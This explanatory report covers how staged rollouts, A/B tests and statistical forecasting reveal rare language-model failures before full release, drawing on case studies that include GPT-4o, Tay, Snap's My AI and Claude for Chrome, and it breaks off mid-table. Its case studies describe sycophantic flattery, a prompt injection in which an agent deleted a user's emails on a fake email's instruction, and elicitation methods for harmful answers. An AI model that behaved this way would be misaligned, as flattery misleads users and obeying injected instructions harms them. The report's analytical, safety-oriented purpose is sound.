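# What staged rollouts and A/B tests reveal before language models reach full scale

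## Kinds of staged release and what counts as finding a problem early

A staged rollout is the release of a new product version to a limited group before everyone else. Developers of chatbots often release new language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies, this way. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of vetted partners. According to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026), it did so at the request of the US government, which wanted to look for threats such as cyberattacks before wide deployment. Most staged rollouts are meant to let the developer find a model's bad behaviour while few people are using it and the problem is still easy to fix. Whether that works depends on who the first users are, what the developer measures, and what counts as finding a problem early.

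### How a chatbot changes, and why its faults come and go

Developers seldom build a chatbot from scratch for an update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI usually updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. They train it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Teams try out many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model.

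The merged model goes through offline evaluations, which test it on prepared prompts without live users. Staff experts also spend time talking to it, and safety tests check how it handles malicious requests and topics such as suicide. The model then goes to a small number of users, and later to everyone. Merging is a weak point because changes that each looked beneficial may do harm in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened in an April 2025 update.

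Testing would be easier if a model gave one fixed answer to each prompt. At every step, however, the model assigns a score zᵢ to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Raising it spreads probability from the top-scoring token to the others, and at zero the software always picks the top-scoring token. Even at zero, identical requests can get different answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the scores fluctuate because servers process each request in a batch with other people's and may send identical requests to different hardware. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in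 about 24% of runs at temperature zero. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

Much of this variation is harmless rewording, but it can determine whether a model misbehaves. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance) every time. Some of this inconsistency came from the temperature changes and from errors by the model that graded the answers, but with the temperature fixed at 1.0, the figure was still about 13 to 24%. Verdicts varied most where the rules are vague. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted material got inconsistent verdicts, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larger commercial models may be more consistent, but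 the experiment did not test them.

A tester who tries a prompt once and gets a good answer has learned little. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) treats each prompt as having its own probability of producing a bad answer, often tiny but above zero. A model can therefore look safe in a small beta test and still fail once it handles billions of requests. Whether a problem shows up depends on the failure rate (the share of messages or conversations in which a given unwanted behaviour occurs) and the exposure (the amount of real use a version has had).

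### Four ways to start small

Staged rollouts fall into four kinds, which differ in who gets the new version first, whether those people are chosen at random, and whether the developer compares them with similar people who still have the old version.

| Kind | Who gets the version first | Random group? | Comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | People who volunteered, or whom the developer invited or vetted | No | Not normally |
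| Regional pilot | Users in one country or a few countries | No | Only other countries, which may differ |
| A/B test | A random share of users | Yes | Yes, users who keep the old version |
| Gradual rollout | A share of traffic that grows in steps, with a chance to stop at each | Usually | Often |

A limited release is a preview only if the developer intends to widen access. The GPT-5.6 release qualified because OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company at first gave only a few vetted partners access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, and hoped to widen access later. If Anthropic had meant to restrict the model permanently, those partners would have been ordinary customers rather than participants in a preview.

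OpenAI ran a regional pilot in November 2025, when it added group chats to ChatGPT, first in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. 9to5Mac reported that a week later the company cited positive early feedback and began extending them worldwide. Group chats were a new feature on top of a model, whereas Microsoft's pilot in India released a chatbot itself.

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Uber engineers Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a typical gradual rollout, in which a feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone, with a day per step. They use "staged rollout" only for this kind of release, which in their account differs from an ordinary A/B test mainly in purpose. An A/B test measures whether a feature succeeds, and analysts look at the result once, at the end. Developers use a gradual rollout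 to check whether the feature is breaking something, so software monitors the measurements continuously and raises an alarm if they worsen. Uber's scheme combines the two methods by keeping a control group as large as the group with the new feature until the last step.

A comparison group is useful even for detecting crude faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance for engineers, gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may pass for ordinary noise, but a chart that separates the two versions shows the fault at once. Comparing the whole service before and after a change is a poor substitute because the users may differ too. If the new version is released on a Monday, the developer may be comparing weekday users with weekend users.

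Choosing users at random makes the two groups alike on average, so the developer can attribute a difference between them to the version. The result then holds for the population from which the users were chosen. Zhao and colleagues warn about a feature that passes an experiment in a couple of cities and is then released in all of them, reaching users whom the experiment barely represented.

Some releases fit more than one row of the table. If a developer invites people to join a beta and gives the new version to a random half of those who sign up, the release is an A/B test inside a limited preview. The comparison between the halves is sound, but only for the kind of people who join betas. Such designs are easy to set up. Android developers, for example, can release an update to a random percentage of users on test tracks as well as among the general public (Google, *Release app updates with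 staged rollouts*).

A country-by-country launch with a fixed timetable and no plan to stop is harder to classify. The first country is a regional pilot in form, because its users get the version first, they were not chosen at random, and nobody there serves as a control. The launch as a whole is not a gradual rollout, because no step gives the developer a chance to halt. It may still reveal a fault before most countries have the version, but this helps only if someone is willing to break the timetable. The effect of a halt also varies. On Google's app store, a halt keeps an update from reaching more people but does not remove it from those who already have it. A rollback goes further by returning users to an earlier version.

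### From beta tests to GPT-2

Developers were trying out software on small groups of people long before chatbots. They tested a program among themselves (the alpha phase), passed it to a wider circle of mostly outside users (the beta phase), and then polished one or more release candidates before the final version. Once software ran on their own servers, companies could send a small share of traffic to a new version and watch what happened. Google calls this canarying, after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

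The early landmark among language models was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. So it released the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger models tend to write more coherently, and that spreading the releases over nine months left time to study the risks of the smaller models before deciding whether to release the next one. OpenAI seems to have developed this plan along the way, since MIT Technology Review dates the company's adoption of a "staged release" to May. In August OpenAI wrote that findings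 from a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to release the largest.

GPT-2's release differs from the four kinds in the table because OpenAI released a larger model at each step, and anyone could download each one as soon as it came out. This makes the evidence less direct. When a fault turns up among the first 1% of a chatbot's users, the other 99% are about to get the same version. Misuse of a 774-million-parameter model shows what a model twice the size might do only if the two behave alike. OpenAI had some evidence that they did. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the average rose only from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10 between the two largest sizes. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but said it could not be aware of all threats.

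Four research organisations, including Cornell, studied the full-size model before its release, in an arrangement similar to a limited preview. Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) rules out a rollback, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Weights can also leak despite a cautious plan. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

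### Three meanings of "sooner"

Many chatbot faults are harder to recognise than a crash. The leading example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI wrote that after its April 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Any one of these replies may look merely kind, and the user may enjoy it, so the pattern may become clear only across many conversations.

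The claim that a staged rollout reveals such a fault sooner can mean three things. First, the developer may notice the fault fewer days after first exposure. Second, the lead time may be longer. Lead time runs from the first usable sign of the problem, meaning one the developer could reasonably act on, to full scale, when all intended users have the version. It is negative if the first usable sign comes after full scale. Third, the fault may harm fewer people before it is fixed.

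An invented example shows how these can differ. Ten million people use a chatbot every day, with use spread evenly over the day, and a new version is sycophantic towards all of them. The complaints become noticeable after one million person-days of use, and withdrawing the version takes one more day.

| Plan | Time until the sign | Lead time | People reached before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 2.4 hours | −2.4 hours | 10 million |
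| 10% for 3 days, then everyone | 1 day | 2 days | 1 million |
| 5% for 20 days, then everyone | 2 days | 18 days | 500,000 |
| 1% for 20 days, then everyone | 10 days | 10 days | 100,000 |

Releasing to everyone at once scores best on the first measure, because more users produce complaints faster. The 5% plan has the longest lead time, and the 1% plan affects the fewest people. Google's guidance describes the same conflict in ordinary software, where replacing the old version everywhere may reveal a defect faster than a small trial would, but exposes all users to the errors in the meantime. Google assumes in its simple model that detection and rollback take about as long either way, so the only benefit of the small trial is that fewer people are affected.

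A developer can lengthen the lead time by postponing the full release, without noticing the problem any earlier. Lead time also depends on what counts as a usable sign of a problem. OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Friday and considered the problem clear by Sunday, which makes the lead time about minus two days. If the unease that some expert testers voiced before launch counts as a sign, the lead time was positive.

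A small trial group does not guarantee little harm, either. One percent of the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is five million people. A group can also be too small to reveal a fault. In *SQR*, a paper on experiments at LinkedIn, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) consider a change that cuts revenue by 1%. A trial on 10% of traffic would not reveal the loss in two weeks, but a trial on 50% would reveal it in two days. The longer trial also does more harm, because it exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of the site's full traffic, compared with one day for the shorter trial. The shorter trial affects more people, though each only briefly, so ranking trials by the number of people affected can give a different order from ranking them by harm done.

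## How much use it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a chatbot handles 1 billion messages a day, and its developer gives a new version to a random 1% of users for three days. The new version answers 30 million messages. If it fails badly on one message in 10 million, and a failure on one message doesn't change the chance of a failure on another, the chance that the test contains such a failure is easy to calculate.

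Write p for the failure rate and N for the exposure in messages. A single message passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and all N messages do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Np is the average number of failures in N messages. Here it is 3, and 1 − e^(−3) is 0.95, so the test has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. The same test does much worse on rarer failures:

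| Failure rate | Average number in the test | Chance of at least one | Failures per day at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 30 | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3 | 26% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.03 | 3% | 1 |

A failure that affects one message in 100 million would probably not occur during the test, but it would happen ten times a day once everyone had the new version. Even a test large enough to average one failure may show none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. The model averages one harmful answer a day, but has a 37% chance of giving none on any given day.

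Tests without live users are smaller, so they are more likely to miss a rare failure. One OpenAI method, for example, replays old conversations through an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a failure in one conversation in 10 million is unlikely to appear among a million simulated ones. The formula gives a chance of about 10%.

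### What a clean test rules out

If the developer sees no failures at all, the calculation can run backwards. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Doctors have used this rule, called the rule of three, for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* uses the exact expression. The two are already close at 30 patients, where the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

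For 30 million clean messages, the upper bound is one failure in 10 million, so a three-day test with no failures is still consistent with up to 100 failures a day at full scale. This daily figure does not depend on the service's total traffic. A chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic would test a thousandth as many messages, which makes the bound on p a thousand times higher, but it would also handle a thousandth as many messages at full scale. Only the share of traffic and the length of the test matter: 3 / (0.01 × 3 days) = 100 a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean messages, which would take 300 days at 1% of traffic, 30 days at 10%, or three days with everybody on the new version.

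The bound is also looser for any particular group of users. If one test message in 1,000 is in Welsh, the test contains 30,000 Welsh messages, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above one in 10,000 for Welsh speakers, a thousand times the bound for the whole service.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one candidate version has handled 30 million messages and another 3 million, both without a failure. The second version's bound is ten times higher only because its test was smaller, so a developer who compared the bounds alone would just be choosing the version with the larger test. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the likely failure rate, such as the record of similar versions, and considering the whole range of uncertainty.

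### Waiting for the first report

So far the calculation has assumed that the developer notices every failure. For many failures, somebody has to complain first. Suppose that users report one failure in 1,000, and that the developer needs three days after the first report to find the cause and withdraw the version. For the failure that strikes one message in 10 million, the averages are:

| | Full scale | 1% test |
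|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 100 | 1 |
| Wait for the first report | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| Failures before the report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Further failures before the fix | 300 | 3 |
| Total failures | 1,300 | 1,003 |

About 1,000 failures occur before the first report either way, because the number depends only on how often users complain. A small test spreads them over a much longer time and reduces the number of failures between the report and the fix from 300 to 3. These are averages, and there is a 5% chance that more than 3,000 failures will occur before anyone reports one.

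No developer would run a 1% test for 1,000 days, and the three-day test has only a 0.3% chance of producing a report. The developer would almost certainly see no complaints, release the version to everyone and hear of the problem about ten days later. The staged rollout would have done practically nothing about this failure, even though the failure had a 95% chance of occurring during the test.

The result is very different for a more common failure. At one message in 10,000, the version fails 100,000 times a day at full scale and 1,000 times a day in the test. The first report comes after about 14 minutes at full scale and after one day in the test. Three more days then bring 300,000 failures at full scale, compared with 3,000 in the test. The average total in both cases comes from the same expression:

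total failures ≈ 1/r + s × M × p × D

Here r is the share of failures that users report, s is the share of traffic on the new version, M is the number of messages a day on the whole service, and D is the number of days from report to fix. A staged rollout reduces s, which appears only in the second term, so it prevents most of the harm when failures are common or slow to fix, but little when they are rare and users seldom report them.

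The first term can be larger than 1/r, because one complaint about a rude or reckless answer may look like an oddity. If the developer needs ten complaints to recognise a pattern, about 10,000 failures will happen first. To shrink the term, the developer has to find failures without waiting for users to complain. Suppose software scans every reply in the test and catches half of the failures. The chance of catching at least one 1-in-10-million failure within three days then rises from 0.3% to 78%. But if the software also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms in those three days, and someone will have to find the one or two real failures among them.

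A lack of user complaints is weaker evidence than a clean inspection because users don't report every failure. If nobody complains in 30 million messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10 million on the rate of reported failures. But if users report only one failure in 1,000, the actual rate could be as high as one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures a day if full scale is one billion daily messages. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

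### When messages are not independent

The sums above treat 30 million messages as 30 million separate chances to see a failure. Often there are far fewer.

Suppose the service has 100 million users who each send ten messages a day. Ten of these users share some unusual circumstance, and the new version fails on everything they send. That makes 100 failures a day, or one message in 10 million, as before. But the test now contains a failure only if at least one of those ten people is in it. With 1% of users in the test, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^10, or a little under 10%. The average number of failures in the test is still 3, but there is now roughly a one-in-ten chance of about 30 failures and a nine-in-ten chance of none.

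Keeping the same people in the test for longer would not help, because it would still leave out the same users. If the developer instead moved a fresh 1% of users into the test each day, the exposure would be the same, but the chance of including at least one of the ten affected users would rise to 26%. For failures of this kind, the rule of three should be applied to users rather than messages. If a million users show no failures, there could still be up to three affected users in every million, or 300 across the service. At ten failures each, they could produce 3,000 failures a day, compared with the bound of 100 from counting messages.

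Other failures appear only after long use. If a model goes wrong only after 50 messages, shorter conversations can't reveal the failure, and N should count only the messages after that point. If it goes wrong only after someone has talked to it every day for a month, a three-day test can't reveal the failure, whether it covers 1% of users or 50%. Adding users can make up for a short test only if the failure can occur before the test ends.

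People who deliberately search for failures can find them with less use than the calculation predicts, because their efforts raise the failure rate. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one reply per request, generated by always choosing the top-scoring token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1% to 27%. Another model graded the replies, and with 10,000 attempts per request, some of these failures may be grading errors. Still, someone who keeps regenerating replies is much more likely to get a harmful answer than someone who takes only one.

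How a request is worded matters even more than how often it is sent. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase the requests without trying to trick anyone, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who found that wording and sent it 1,000 times would get about 190 harmful answers, almost twice as many as the whole service in the example produces in a day. If they published the wording, the failure rate measured in the test would soon be out of date.

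Developers can also search for failures before release, and will find many that ordinary use would take years to reveal, but it is hard to say how often those failures will occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a deliberate search loses the probabilities of the failures it finds, while random sampling preserves them but yields too few rare failures. They therefore approach the failure in stages. They draw random prompts, keep those that produced the worst replies, generate variations on them, and repeat. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so if one prompt in ten passes each of six stages, the failure has a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive replies. But their prompts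 were strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, and they say the results do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

Jones and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, try to forecast failures at full scale from a small test in which none occurred. They call each prompt's chance of producing a bad answer its elicitation probability. A prompt that gets a good reply today may have an elicitation probability of one in a billion or one in 50, and a developer who knows which can see how close the model came to failing.

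A tester measures the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, but it stretches out the very small probabilities, and it has no upper or lower limit. The tester then takes the ten prompts with the highest scores and estimates, for each, the share S of all prompts that score higher. The logarithm of this share, plotted against the score, should form roughly a straight line:

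log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Least-squares regression gives the line's slope a, which is negative, and its intercept b. Extending the line gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Inverting the first formula converts this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the plot becomes a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. They do not prove it, so the case for using the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

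In practical terms, a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. With just two points for simplicity, the forecast continues like this:

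| Share of prompts at or above this level | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The worst prompt in the test would fail about once in 10,000 tries, so the tester would probably see no failures. But among 100,000 prompts, the worst is forecast to fail about once in 60 tries. With a forecast for the whole range of prompts, the tester can calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier occurrence formula with a separate probability for each message.

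To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used small sets of queries, mostly between 100 and 1,000, to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were.

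A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts outside it must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, because the average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. Most of these misses must concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. For safety, the direction of the error matters more. Forecasts that are too low are falsely reassuring, so developers would probably prefer a method that errs towards false alarms. These forecasts were still too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

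The method also worked for unwanted behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option in a questionnaire is very different from acting on it.

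The number of samples needed is one obstacle to using such forecasts on a live service. In most of the misuse tests, the researchers avoided repeated sampling by calculating the model's probability of giving one exact answer, which misses the many other ways to give the same information. When they did sample repeatedly, they were limited to 10,000 queries per subject. Angell and colleagues offer a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Averaging the weighted failures gives the original failure rate. The method requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has and an outside tester of a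 commercial model usually lacks.

These experiments also tested forecasts only over a limited range, with the larger set at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller one. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a single day of the billion-message service would require extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold over longer ranges, but checking this would be difficult because it would require measuring the elicitation probability of a billion prompts.

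The most important assumption is that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Staged rollouts can help because a limited group of real users supplies more realistic prompts than a test writer would. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past conversations or a small beta test, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. The first users may still differ from later ones, and attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

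Prompts drawn from the same source can also mislead if the test is small. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. For each model, at the number of later prompts where the forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. This test was harsh because it used fewer than half as many prompts as Jones and colleagues' smallest sets. When Schwarzer and Niekum used larger test sets with one small model and a similar measure, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000.

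They attribute some low forecasts to rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them describes only how the model handles those. Fitting a different curve would not help, because the data contain no examples of the rare kind. Checking that the test prompts resemble later ones overall is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can have almost the same distribution of risk scores by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous prompts.

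## How preview users differ from the users who come later

Even a preview with plenty of use and no failures can mislead if people later send different kinds of messages. A preview is representative if its failure rate is a fair guide to the rate at full scale. This requires four things to stay about the same: who uses the product, what they use it for, which features it has, and how hard people try to make it fail.

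The effect of the mix of users is a matter of weighted averages. Divide the users into groups. Group i sends a share wᵢ of the messages in the preview and a share vᵢ of the messages at full scale, and the new version fails on a share pᵢ of that group's messages. Then

failure rate in the preview = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

failure rate at full scale = Σᵢ vᵢpᵢ

Suppose teenagers send 1% of the messages in a preview and 20% at full scale. Suppose also that the model fails on one in 1,000 of their messages and one in 100,000 of everyone else's.

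| | Preview | Full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' failures per million messages | 10 | 200 |
| Other users' failures per million messages | 9.9 | 8 |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Teenagers' share of all failures | 50% | 96% |

The failure rate rises tenfold, even though the version is the same and nobody behaves differently. A developer who knows which users are teenagers can correct for this by measuring each group's failure rate in the preview and weighting it by the group's expected share at full scale. But the preview has to be large enough to measure each group's rate reliably. Among 100,000 preview messages, only 1,000 would come from teenagers, with one failure on average.

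If each group's failure rate stays the same, the overall rate can grow by at most the largest ratio vᵢ/wᵢ, which is 20 here. The upper bound from the rule of three rises by the same factor. Thirty million preview messages without a failure would then rule out only failure rates above one in 500,000. On a service with a billion daily messages, that is 2,000 failures a day instead of 100. If a group is missing from the preview, its wᵢ is zero and the ratio sets no limit.

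Weighting preview results by user group cannot correct for changes in the failure rate within each group. Those rates can change when the product gains a new feature or when people deliberately try to make it fail.

### Publicity brings hostile testers

In May 2023 Google began an opt-in trial of AI-written answers in its search results. A year later it launched them for everyone in the United States as AI Overviews, and within days people were sharing odd answers on social media. One answer presented claims from a satirical article about eating rocks as fact, and another repeated a forum user's advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue.

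According to *AI Overviews*, Google's explanation of the episode, the company's testing before launch went beyond a trial with volunteers to include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), samples of typical queries and a test on a share of search traffic. If Google chose that traffic at random, the test covered ordinary searchers as well as enthusiasts. It still had almost no chance of including "How many rocks should I eat?", because practically nobody had searched for that before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, and the AI answer relied on the satire, which a geological software company had republished on its website.

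Google also saw nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Suppose the feature gets one in 20 such searches wrong, and publicity raises their share of all searches from one in a million to one in 1,000. These failures would then rise from one in every 20 million searches to one in every 20,000. A preview is unlikely to attract many such searches, because it is less fun to provoke errors in a product that few people can use.

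Many of the resulting failures are harmless, because someone who asks how many rocks to eat as a joke won't follow the advice. But the joke questions exposed weaknesses that could also affect sincere users, such as people who want to stop cheese from sliding off their pizza. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, such as detecting nonsensical queries better and relying less on satire and forum posts.

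Publicity is also a noisy source of evidence. Google complained of a very large number of faked screenshots, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression and smoking in pregnancy. It said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI answer. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers in general. It also counts each distinct query once, however many people type it, so it does not measure how often searchers saw bad advice.

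Microsoft had met hostile users even sooner after launching its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a young American woman and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began within hours to repeat and then generate racially and politically charged messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked.

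Microsoft treated the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, as a reason to expect that a similar bot would work elsewhere. XiaoIce was a separate product rather than a preview of Tay. Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them. The article added that China heavily censors its internet, and that the authorities would probably have silenced people who tried to draw the bot into offensive conversations. If so, even millions of users gave Microsoft little information about how a chatbot would cope with hostile users on Twitter.

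This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the two bots also differed in language and platform. The journalist Peter Bright, quoted in a comparison published by Santa Clara University, found it tempting to blame the environment but called this an intuition. Lee had described Tay as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft therefore knew the users would be different, but it still opened Tay to all of Twitter at once.

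### Paying subscribers and trusted testers

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released its chatbot My AI more gradually, giving it to paying subscribers in late February 2023 and beginning to release it to everyone on 19 April. Two weeks before the full launch, Snap published *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023). It had learned about many kinds of misuse from subscribers who tried to trick the chatbot. It had since started using the birthdates on people's accounts so that My AI would consider a user's age even if the user never mentioned it. It was also adding software that could temporarily block people who abused the chatbot.

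My AI's staged rollout gave the developer time to make changes before most users arrived, but the subscribers may not have revealed the most serious problem. That problem came to public attention in March, when the newspaper column *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI* described tests by a member of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. The tester, an adult, posed as a teenager and received unsafe advice from My AI about a sexual predator. According to the column, 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used Snapchat. Teenagers were therefore a large part of the intended audience, whatever their share of the subscribers.

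Snap's own review of My AI could miss the fault that the outside tester found, because it searched conversations for references to subjects such as violence, drugs, bullying and sexually explicit terms. Advice can be dangerous for a 13-year-old without containing any forbidden language. Snap's reviewers judged that only 0.01% of the chatbot's replies broke the rules, most commonly by repeating a user's inappropriate words.

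Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* reported that over 150 million people sent the chatbot more than 10 billion messages in the first two months of the wider release. At one reply per message, the subscribers' rate of 0.01% would mean about a million rule-breaking replies. On 21 April, two days after the full launch began, Fortune (2023) reported on false statements that My AI had made about location data. Users can encounter this kind of fault without attacking the chatbot, just by asking what it knows about them.

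In Anthropic's preview of a browser agent, the main danger came from websites rather than users. The agent is a Chrome extension that lets the company's chatbot, Claude, read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In an example from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a fake security email asked for messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

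Anthropic found this attack in its own tests, before any outside user had the extension. It ran the preview because its staff could not reproduce the variety of sites that people visit or the ways malicious content appears on them. But it chose the first 1,000 users from subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans, and wanted trusted people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It also blocked financial services sites and advised users to avoid other sites with financial, legal or medical information.

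These precautions were a sensible way to protect the testers, but they also excluded many of the people and sites that criminals would most like to attack. Criminals also have little reason to design an attack for 1,000 people scattered across the web. A preview like this can show how the agent handles ordinary pages and whether the safeguards get in the way, but it is a poor guide to how often criminals will attack once millions of people have the extension.

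Access widened in steps. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) give the dates: 1,000 users on 26 August 2025, 10,000 on 16 September, the rest of the Max waiting list on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November and all paying customers on 18 December. The general release followed on 26 August 2026, a year after the preview began. Meanwhile Anthropic trained its models to resist injected instructions and improved the classifiers, the separate AI systems that scan web content for attacks. It also kept changing its tests:

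| Test | What Anthropic tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 prepared cases | Agent without the new safeguards | 23.6% |
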